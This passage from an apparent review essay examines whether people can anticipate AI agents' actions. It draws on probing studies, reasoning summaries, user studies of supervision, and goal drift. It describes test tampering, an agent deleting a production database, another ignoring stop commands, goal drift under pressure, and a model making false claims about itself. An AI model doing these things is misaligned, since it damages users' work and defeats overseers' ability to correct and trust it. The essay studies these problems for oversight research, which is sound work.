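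As with other post-hoc reasoning, a reader could have predicted the call from the steered text about "Baby Shark", but could not have worked out from it what would have changed the decision.

### Whether the prompt would have been enough

Esakkiraja and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline, so it is unclear how much their early probes found beyond the contents of the prompt. The prompt may explain much of what they found, because some When2Call examples include no tools, and they built their BFCL set from one group of tasks where no available tool fits the request and another where one does. A person who compared the request with the tools could probably predict many of the calls, and so might a program that detected differences in wording between the two groups.

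A single word in the prompt can determine whether a model calls a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept 500 pairs in which Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, called a tool for the first verb and answered in text for the second. A program that checked only the verb would predict every decision in these pairs. Because the researchers selected the pairs for this contrast, the results don't show how often wording determines a call in ordinary use.

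Gong and colleagues also averaged the difference in activations between the two requests in each pair, measured at one layer and at the last token of the prompt. Adding this difference made the model call the tool on all the held-out "discuss"-type requests, and subtracting it stopped all the calls on the "write"-type requests. Because they changed the activations before the model had written anything, this is stronger evidence that the model decides at that point than steering throughout the reasoning is. But the model wasn't reasoning in this test, so it had to decide by then.

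Much of the tendency to call a tool came from the instructions around the request. The text showing the model how to format a tool call alone raised the probability of a call to nearly 1 for both kinds of request. A developer who reads only the agent's reasoning may never see that text, especially if it comes with her coding tool. If she knows the instructions and the available tools, she might predict routine calls without the reasoning, though none of these studies tested people.

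### A decision that forms during the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) included the text-only baseline and found a different result. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. It might speak, for example, if the group had accepted a wrong deadline. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 for a program that saw only the conversation's text. That difference is negligible given the variation between test splits. After the model reasoned, the probe's AUROC was 0.976.

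They also probed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The scores stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 and rose only at the end. Some of that rise may occur because the model has by then written something like "so I should stay silent", which a probe can detect in the activations. The late score is therefore weak evidence of when the decision formed, and the low earlier scores are more informative.

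A probe can miss information that the model uses. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning halfway and made the model decide, 27.7% of its decisions changed. When they replaced all the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, 40.3% changed. The first half of the reasoning therefore influenced the decision before the probe could read the decision from the activations.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree:

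- **The task.** A request and a list of tools often make it clear whether a call is possible. The conversations contained few words that gave away whether the model would speak.
- **What the model had learned.** Qwen3 models have a special marker for starting a tool call, and Gong and colleagues link such markers to dedicated training. By contrast, Qwen3-8B had no useful habit for joining conversations. Without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.
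- **The controls.** Mendi and Bent compared conversations of the same kind, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising where an example came from. When they used full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, the early probe did modestly better than the text-only baseline.

Training can also change when the decision appears. Mendi and Bent trained a version of Qwen3-8B to output its decision directly. A probe could predict the decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. An early signal is expected because this version has to decide at once. It also made better decisions overall than the reasoning version, but it produced no reasoning for a supervisor to read.

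The shop's agent may therefore make some decisions before it writes out its reasoning and others while writing it. Running the tests after an edit is routine, and the agent's activations may reveal that choice before it writes anything. Two conflicting tests are a less familiar problem, and the agent may work out what to do about them in its reasoning.

### The belief-action gap

An agent may also have the information it needs and still act against it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this in a small maze. GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole map, wrote its reasoning and moved one cell up, down, left or right.

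The researchers trained probes to estimate the agent's belief about its situation: where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then inferred how much the agent valued each situation, by searching for values that would make its observed moves look sensible. Let $q$ be the estimated belief, $g$ the inferred value, and $T(s,a)$ the situation that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best available action minus that of the action the agent took:

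$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Suppose the probes indicate an 80% chance that the agent thinks it is in cell A and a 20% chance that it thinks it is in cell B. Moving up is worth 3 from A and 1 from B, while moving left is worth 1 from A and 4 from B. The expected values are

$$\text{up: } 0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6 \qquad\qquad \text{left: } 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 = 1.6$$

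If the agent moves left, the gap is 1. If it moves up, the gap is 0, even if the agent is really in B, because the gap measures whether the move is consistent with the belief, not whether the belief is true.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to choose without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. The agent's location became harder to decode after reasoning, so the improvement didn't seem to come from representing the maze more accurately. In three failures the researchers examined, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

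The gap is only as reliable as the inferred values, which predicted the agent's moves poorly. In situations the researchers had set aside, the values correctly predicted 29.2% of moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of moves made after it. Guessing evenly among the four directions would get 25%. The moves made without reasoning were also quite unevenly distributed, so always guessing the most common move would probably beat 29.2%.

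The researchers fitted separate values to the moves made with and without reasoning. Values that fit the moves better tend to produce a smaller gap, so part of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may reflect a better fit rather than a more consistent agent. The result is suggestive, but a supervisor could not use these values to predict what the agent will do.

### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues have stronger evidence about when the agent settles on a move, and this evidence doesn't depend on the inferred values. They stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced the model to name a move, and recorded the probability it gave each direction. The commitment point is the earliest of these points after which the most probable move never changes.

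The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning text. On average, the move the agent eventually made had a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the text and 0.92 in the last quarter. In 753 of the 1,276 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence in which the agent committed to the move. The forced choice settled before that sentence in nearly all of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens.

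A reader might be able to guess the move before the end of the 523 tokens. The agent had usually mentioned some candidate move by the time it committed, and the researchers counted a written commitment only if no later sentence mentioned a different move. Nobody tested how early a person could guess the move from the text.

The commitment point can also be identified only in hindsight. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. Even when one move had a probability above 0.9, the agent's preference had an 8.9% chance of changing again, so a monitor that reported the decision as soon as the probability passed 0.9 would sometimes be wrong. At 100 tokens a second, 523 tokens give about five seconds' warning, which is very little for a person, although a program could use it to hold back an edit.

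The reasoning text can still affect the model's decision even when the model commits to a move early. The researchers combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model then gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move from the decision that supplied the prompt.

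They also added a sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent's preference always switched to the suggested move when the move it went on to make had a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases overall. One new sentence can therefore change a settled preference that would have lasted through the rest of the text. If the developer can add a correction during the reasoning, it may work even after the agent has settled on an edit.

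Changing the activations worked much less well. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens or so with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases at best. The researchers could predict fairly well from the same place in the model how firmly it preferred a move. But that is different from knowing which move it prefers, so the failure to control its choice is not very surprising. Other edits might work better.

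### Forecasting several moves

Researchers can also use probes to look for actions further ahead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B cross grids of different sizes and tried to decode up to ten of its future moves from its internal activity at a single moment. They trained a small network on 3,000 runs to predict all ten moves at once, so that it couldn't use one predicted move to guess the next.

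The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning, and 66.5% from activations after it. Accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences of moves. From activations before the reasoning, the decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing, and all of the first seven in 3.8%.

If every move had the same 41.5% chance of a correct prediction, independently of the others, five in a row would come out right about 1.2% of the time:

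$$0.415^5 \approx 0.012$$

The actual 7.3% is six times as high, which suggests that the correct predictions cluster in particular runs, perhaps those where the agent walks in a straight line. The decoder predicted the next four moves better after the reasoning than before it, but did worse from the fifth move onward. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations towards the immediate action.

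Random guessing is a weak baseline, because someone with the map could predict that the agent will take the shortest route. In mazes without loops, which have only one shortest route, the agent made the best move 66.6% of the time, so predicting from the map would have been about as accurate there as the decoder was across all grids after the reasoning. As with tool calls, an observer may be able to learn much of what a probe reveals by looking at the agent's situation.

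The agent also reasoned from scratch at every step, so the decoded moves may not have been a plan it was following. A forecast of a coding agent's next five commands would almost certainly be less accurate, because a coding agent has far more than four possible actions and has to respond to test results.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model becomes confident of its final answer. They call the reasoning performative if the model keeps writing after that point without revealing its confidence. The term describes a mismatch between the text and the activations and doesn't require an intention to deceive.

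Researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by probing their internal activity, forcing them to answer early, and having a monitor read their written reasoning. On easier questions that mostly required recall, the final answer could be predicted far earlier with the probes than with the monitor. On difficult science questions that required several steps, the models appeared to reason their way to the answer. When the researchers used a probe to determine when to stop the reasoning, the models wrote up to 80% fewer tokens on the easier questions and up to 30% fewer on the difficult ones, with similar accuracy.

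Passages where a model backtracked or had a sudden insight appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large changes of belief. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine uncertainty. But the result is about whole responses, so it doesn't show that each "wait" marks a change of mind. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues reproduce a maths solution in which Qwen checked its work 13 times and never changed its answer.

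A long discussion is therefore weak evidence that a model is still undecided. If the shop's agent writes two paragraphs about whether to change the test, the developer may wait for its conclusion even though the choice is already nearly certain.

### Whether a probe beats a careful reader

A probe is useful to a supervisor only if it predicts better than she could by reading the reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues compared probes with GPT-5.2, which was given the reasoning text, and with a simple classifier based on the text's word frequencies. Probes or the word classifier beat GPT-5.2 on six of nine tasks. Both had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, whereas GPT-5.2 was given a handful at most.

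One task was to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers trained the probes on other subjects and tested them on maths puzzles, where every probe had an AUROC above 0.90. GPT-5.2 nearly always predicted that the reasoning would stop, but it stopped in only half the cases. The word classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2, so the text contained at least part of the signal, which GPT-5.2 failed to detect.

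In another task, the prompt offered Gemma 3 27B a command for shutting itself down, and a user then repeatedly told it that its answer was wrong. The probes best predicted whether it would use the command in its next response. But when GPT-5.2 gave a score from 0 to 100, it ranked the cases about as well, with a similar AUROC. It did worse mainly because of a badly chosen cut-off for predicting a shutdown.

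Neither approach was reliable when the subject changed. In one test, prompts mentioned a professor's opinion, and the methods were used to detect whether that opinion had influenced the answer. The score was the share of influenced answers correctly identified multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified, so guessing would score about 0.25. GPT-5.2, given no examples, scored 0.77 on familiar kinds of question and 0.46 on a new kind, about everyday physical situations. The best probe scored 0.67 on the new kind. When predicting how confident Qwen would say it was, every method was close to chance on a new subject.

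This is a problem for agents in long deployments, whose work and surroundings change. Mendi and Bent found that a probe trained on short, reconstructed conversations performed close to chance on complete ones. Steering may carry over better. Gong and colleagues took a direction found in short coding requests and applied it in the middle of simulated customer-service conversations, with thousands of tokens of history and at least 16 tools. Steering along this direction suppressed 36.7% of the tool calls and induced calls in 70% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Steering in a random direction changed at most 1.5% of decisions. But these runs did not involve reasoning, and they tested whether the model would call a tool, not which command it would send.

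To build a probe for tampering, the developer would need access to her agent's activations, which providers of proprietary models generally don't offer. She would also need many recorded steps in which the agent changed a test to make it pass, and enough legitimate edits to similar files that the probe couldn't rely on the file name. After a model update, she would have to check the probe again on new steps, because it might no longer detect the same decision.

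## Studies of people supervising agents at work

Most developers can't probe their agent's activations and see only what its maker displays, which is often less than the full reasoning text. In studies of such displays, participants often missed the agent's mistakes while feeling confident in its work. But most of these studies tested whether people could judge what an agent had done, not whether they could predict its next action.

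### What the screen shows

OpenAI's reasoning models produce internal reasoning tokens before they respond, according to its developer documentation, *Reasoning models*. Anyone who runs the company's open-weight gpt-oss models can read this text in full. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says its hosted models don't offer the text "for the time being". Developers get summaries instead, but only if they ask for them, according to documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?* The level of detail the "summarizers" provide varies by model, according to an OpenAI guide quoted in another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, by JD42.

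Reasoning summaries can be missing before tool calls, where a supervisor needs them because an agent acts through those calls. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread about the older models o3 and o4-mini, one developer reported that summaries usually appeared before text replies but often not directly before a tool call. The developer suspected that the reasoning there was too short to summarise. A reply giving the company's internal position called such omissions "known and expected" when a request includes tools, and announced an improved system for GPT-5 models. Newer models may no longer have the problem, but supervisors who rely on summaries have reason to check.

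An accurate summary can still leave out what matters for prediction. Suppose the shop's agent reasons that rounding after the sum gives 4.78, and adds that changing the test's expected value would be quicker. "Compared ways to resolve the rounding error" is a fair summary, but it omits the only warning of tampering. Still, a shorter text isn't necessarily worse, as Mayne and colleagues found when they compared short explanations with raw reasoning. A prediction test could settle the matter for a particular product by comparing three conditions:

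$$\text{share of the gain kept} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{summary}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no text}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full text}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no text}}}$$

If the developer correctly predicts the agent's next action at 60 of 100 stops without any text, 66 with the summary and 70 with the full text, the summary provides 60% of the full text's gain.

Even someone who reads all of an agent's reasoning can be wrong about what remains in its context. In its gpt-oss guide, OpenAI tells developers to keep the reasoning while the model makes a series of tool calls, but to drop it from later turns once the model has given its final reply. If the agent decided on Monday never to touch the receipt test and wrote this only in its reasoning, the developer may still remember the decision after it has been dropped from the agent's context.

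Other products combine several kinds of display. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) describes agents that run in a text terminal, where one stream of text serves as conversation, explanation, record of actions and means of approval. Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, shows an editable plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a live view of the browser.

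*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) distinguishes three levels of transparency: the agent's current state, its reasoning, and its intended actions and their predicted outcomes. Only the third is meant to help people anticipate what the agent will do next. An action log does not provide this information, and reasoning text provides it only when the agent happens to mention its next steps. A plan provides it by design, as long as the agent follows the plan.

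### Judging, approving and predicting

The developer catches an error afterwards by comparing the finished work with what she wanted. She approves a plan if she decides it would be acceptable for the agent to carry it out. Predicting an action requires her to say what the agent will do, whether or not it is a good idea.

She can succeed at one of these and fail at another. She may correctly predict that the agent will move the rounding but not realise that this breaks the receipts. She may fail to predict that it will change the test's expected value but notice the change as soon as she opens the file. She may also be right to approve a plan that the agent then abandons, as the agents in Oota and colleagues' experiments often did.

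Catching an agent's error afterwards is enough if the supervisor can undo the damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes the case of a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Only someone who had anticipated the deletion could have prevented it. In another case, an agent began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Even a timely warning would not have helped there without a stop command that worked.

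### Checking an agent's answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before. In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and calculating what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan and take over the browser, and the agent needed their approval for irreversible actions.

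The results were still wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe collections and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

According to the log of the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained two. So an action log, which *From Watching to Steering* prefers to the agent's own narrative, helps only if it records what happened. Magentic-UI's log describes actions in words, and these descriptions can be wrong, like the rest of the agent's account.

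The agent was slow, so many participants wanted to leave it running and come back later. Someone who works this way reads the reasoning after the agent has acted, too late to use it to predict the agent's actions.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three experimental displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a list of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written account and 65% with the list. However, each display came with its own three questions, which may explain some of the difference.

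Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process. The steps matched what these participants expected, which seems to have reassured them about details they hadn't checked. A predictable agent may therefore not be easier to supervise. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of Explanations in Agentic AI Systems* (Watkins, Moss and Manuvinakurike) reports a related result from Intel Labs, where reviewers rated the output of an assistant for factory technicians. Their ratings of its reasoning were only weakly correlated with their ratings of its answers. In one case, the system claimed that it couldn't respond in several languages and defended the claim at length, although tests showed that it could, so a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

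For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the usual log and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The reported accuracy was 72.9% with the standard display and 77.1% with the new one. The counts below were calculated from those figures and the average confidence ratings.

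| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that they would otherwise have rejected. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the confidence interval for this difference includes zero. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new display, though the interval for that increase only just excludes zero.

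The researchers had prepared the new display by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the list showed a green tick, and the researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. As in Hong and Roth's prediction test, the extra information raised confidence more than accuracy. But the participants in this study were checking completed work, and the researchers did not ask them to predict what the agent would do next.

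### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a similar test with code. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent to write six short functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two failed the automatic checks because of a defect, which a comment pointed out. The other two had a silent defect, which the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

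They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Hardly anyone simply accepted the code. The researchers traced what happened in each of the 71 cases:

- In 65, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks.
- In 40, they looked into a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, this produced evidence of the defect.
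- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then fixed the defect. They fixed two more without a targeted test.

The largest loss came before anyone had run a relevant test. One function was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its own code, would not necessarily have revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to suspect that the agent might mishandle refunds, which is close to predicting what the agent would do. People who are good at anticipating an agent may therefore also be good at finding its errors, but the study didn't measure anticipation separately.

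Participants with more programming experience fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. After seeing their results for the first three tasks, participants improved from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence hardly changed. The researchers found no increase in how often participants checked in the second round, but the checks led participants to recognise the defect more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

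Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest that a visible failure makes people more vigilant for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct solution came in between. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If their vigilance had merely worn off, they should have returned to about that level, not fallen below it. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so chance or differences between the participants may explain much of the gap. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

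### Permission requests, plans and interruptions

Evidence on how people supervise agents in daily work comes mainly from self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 67% said they check the agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of actions to understand what it did, but 42% said they sometimes cut this short or skip it because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee said the reasoning disappeared once the agent gave its final answer.

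Most respondents (73%) said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, but 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee described approving an action expecting one thing and then seeing the agent do another. This is a failed prediction from real work, but a single account can't show how common such failures are.

Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully and 21% said they approve by default. About 64% look more closely when a request is unexpected. These developers are already informally predicting the agent's actions to decide which requests to check closely. This works only if a dangerous action looks unusual. At the online shop, a request to edit a file in the test folder may look routine whether the agent is adding a test or falsifying one.

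Approving each action also doesn't guarantee that people stop the harmful ones. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The experiment compared approving each action, leaving the review to a model, and writing policies in advance. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants chose "ask me" for most of their rules, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the requests came. The failure therefore lay largely in judging requests already on the screen, rather than in anticipating what an agent might do, which writing a good policy requires.

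After refusing an agent's request, the developer may still be unable to predict its next action. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued its work another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the developer at the shop refuses an edit to the test's expected value, she knows only that this edit won't happen. The agent might repair the function, or it might delete the test or mark it to be skipped.

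Other studies of plans and checkpoints concern preferences or trust, according to later researchers' summaries. Salerno and colleagues report that 48 participants in a study by Zhou and colleagues preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. Confirming early can prevent one mistake from causing others, but preferring to do so doesn't show that people foresaw the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not help them trust the agent appropriately.

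Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 69% said they interrupt agents during a run when necessary, but this figure doesn't show whether they step in before or after a mistake. People who want to step in early need timely information. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people tried commercial agents, and 14 of them met at least one operational error. Participants wanted very different amounts of information about the agent's progress, and some had trouble understanding its output whichever amount they preferred.

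### Adding prediction to studies of supervision

Professionals came closer to anticipating an agent in one case. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports a study in which air traffic controllers thought aloud while two agents, Hawk and Falcon, managed a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft each agent considered relevant. The controllers noticed that Hawk treated one aircraft catching up with another as a risk, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". They concluded that Hawk was too cautious in such cases.

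A controller who knows this could probably predict how Hawk will handle the next slow catch-up. The study examined whether the controllers could make sense of the agents' plans and how this affected their trust, but it didn't score predictions. The researchers could do that by pausing the simulation before each of Hawk's instructions and asking the controllers to predict it.

Studies need to test anticipation directly because a display can improve trust without improving anticipation. In *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), people supervised a robot moving through simulated city streets, with one of three levels of information about it. The information helped them trust the robot appropriately without overloading them. But more information did not improve their situation awareness, a broader measure that usually includes anticipating what will happen next.

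The studies of error detection could also measure prediction by adding one question. The researchers could have asked participants, before Magentic-UI opened the aquarium's website, what it would do if it found no youth price and how sure they were. Dissanayake and colleagues could have asked, before the agent wrote the billing function, how likely it was to handle refunds correctly. Brier scores for these answers would show whether people who predict an agent's actions well also catch more of its errors.

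These sessions lasted about an hour, and most participants were new to the system they were supervising. In a long deployment, a developer knows her agent better but watches it less. To test prediction in that setting, researchers should therefore ask her to predict the agent's next action at the moments when she would normally check on it, such as before she approves a command or leaves the agent alone for the afternoon.

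## How agents change over long use

What a developer learns about her agent in its first weeks helps her only while the agent keeps behaving the same way. Drift is a lasting change in how it behaves, and it can happen during a run, across sessions, or when the provider replaces the model. The reasoning text may look the same throughout, because it is only one of the things that determine the action. A fuller version of the formula for the agent loop shows the others:

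$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid g, c_t, m)$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $c_t$ is the part of the record the model can still read (including its latest reasoning), $m$ is its notes from earlier sessions, and $v$ is the model version.

A developer may read the same stated reasoning from an agent at different times and see different edits follow. Suppose the shop's agent writes "The receipt test still fails, so I will get it passing." On the first morning, the context $c_t$ includes the developer's instruction to leave the tests alone, and the agent repairs the function. Hundreds of steps later, that instruction may have dropped out of $c_t$. After some months, the memory $m$ may include a note that the team once changed a test's expected value. After an update, the policy $\pi_v$ may give the same instruction less weight.

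Researchers have measured drift during a run in controlled experiments. Evidence on new versions comes mostly from a company's tests of its own models, and evidence on memory across sessions comes mainly from theory and simulation.

### Goals that slip during a run

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) gave each agent a goal, such as maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards the opposite goal, without telling it to switch. The drift score compares this run with an undisturbed one. An agent that put 80% of its available money into stocks that served its goal in the undisturbed run, and 60% under pressure, would score 0.2.

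All four models drifted to some degree. When the prompt only told them to maximise profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding that profit was their "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As the context grew, agents also became more likely to repeat patterns from their own history, and this tendency went together with drift.

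Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same simulation. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had them take over for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

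An agent is especially misleading to a reader when it names the right goal but fails to serve it. In another test by Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini minimised emissions for 32 steps as a temporary goal and was then supposed to switch to maximising profit. Ten steps after the switch, a newer model took over. Most of the newer models tested recognised that the goal was now profit and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks. But they kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited, although the instructions applied to the whole budget.

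Suppose such an agent inherits 80 million in low-emission stocks and invests 10 million for profit in each of ten quarters. When all the money is invested, Menon and colleagues' drift score is the share in the wrong stocks:

$$\frac{80}{80 + 100} \approx 0.44$$

Someone who reads the agent's statement "my goal is now profit" would correctly predict all ten purchases but would not notice that the agent should also have been selling. A test that scored only the purchase predictions would therefore give that reader a perfect score, even though nearly half the portfolio conflicted with the goal.

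Some apparent drift may occur because agents interpret the instructions differently than intended. When the prompt did not say explicitly that the budget included existing holdings, agents often wrote messages that fitted the goal but still scored above zero for drift. GPT-5 mini followed the goal consistently only with the more explicit prompt. Developers can fix this by writing clearer instructions, but it is harder to correct a model that understands the goal and doesn't follow it.

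The takeover experiment under pressure relied on one run by GPT-4o-mini, and the newer models' results varied considerably between repetitions. In a second simulation, of emergency-room triage, the effect of an inherited history depended strongly on the setting. Thirty steps is also short compared with a run that lasts days. Still, the handover is realistic. If a cheap model starts the repair at the shop and a stronger one finishes it, the stronger one may continue edits it would not have started.

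### Whether drift levels off

One might expect an agent to move a little further from its instructions with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift can instead settle at a stable level. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for behaviour consistent with the goal. At each turn $t$, they measured how much the test model's probabilities for the next words, $q_t$, differed from GPT-4.1's, $p_t$:

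$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models give every continuation $y$ the same probability. In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a text under fixed rules while the requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, they played customers in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. In both tasks, the divergence fluctuated within a limited range and did not keep growing. Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns four and seven generally lowered the divergence, although it later rose again for some models.

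To estimate the level at which drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t \qquad\qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

If $b$ is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and $D^*$ is the level at which the average change is zero. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, $D^*$ was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them, or 14% lower.

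A negative $b$ is weaker evidence of a stable level than it seems, because random variation alone produces one. A more ordinary value usually follows an unusually high one, even if the average is slowly rising. The flat curves are better evidence, but they cover only about eight to ten turns.

If an agent's drift levels off, a collaborator may be able to get used to it. But a model's behaviour can keep changing even while its divergence from GPT-4.1 stays constant, because it can differ in new ways by the same amount. The divergence also measures differences in wording, and two models can word a reply very differently but send the same command.

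### What a compressed context leaves out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run approaches the limit, many agents replace the older part of their history with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction that appears nowhere else in the context, that instruction can no longer influence the agent directly.

Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, point out that information can disappear in this way without any component reporting an error. They cite recent work in which compaction led to lost constraints. Their own measurements don't test this, because every message in the conversations they analysed reached the next turn unchanged.

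*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related problem in OpenAI's own agents, which were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. OpenAI says that training them to remember better produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It gives no figures and doesn't distinguish between instructions that had dropped out of the context and instructions that were still there but no longer affected the model's behavior. Repeating the instruction would solve the first problem but might not solve the second.

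Even reliable summaries can lose a good deal over a long run. If each one keeps a particular instruction with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it survives ten rounds is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Real summaries probably preserve the main goal better than a developer's passing remark, such as "leave the receipt test alone until Friday". If a summary omits the remark, the developer still remembers it and expects the agent to leave the test alone. She may not be able to tell from the agent's reasoning that the remark is gone, because the agent may never have mentioned it even while following it.

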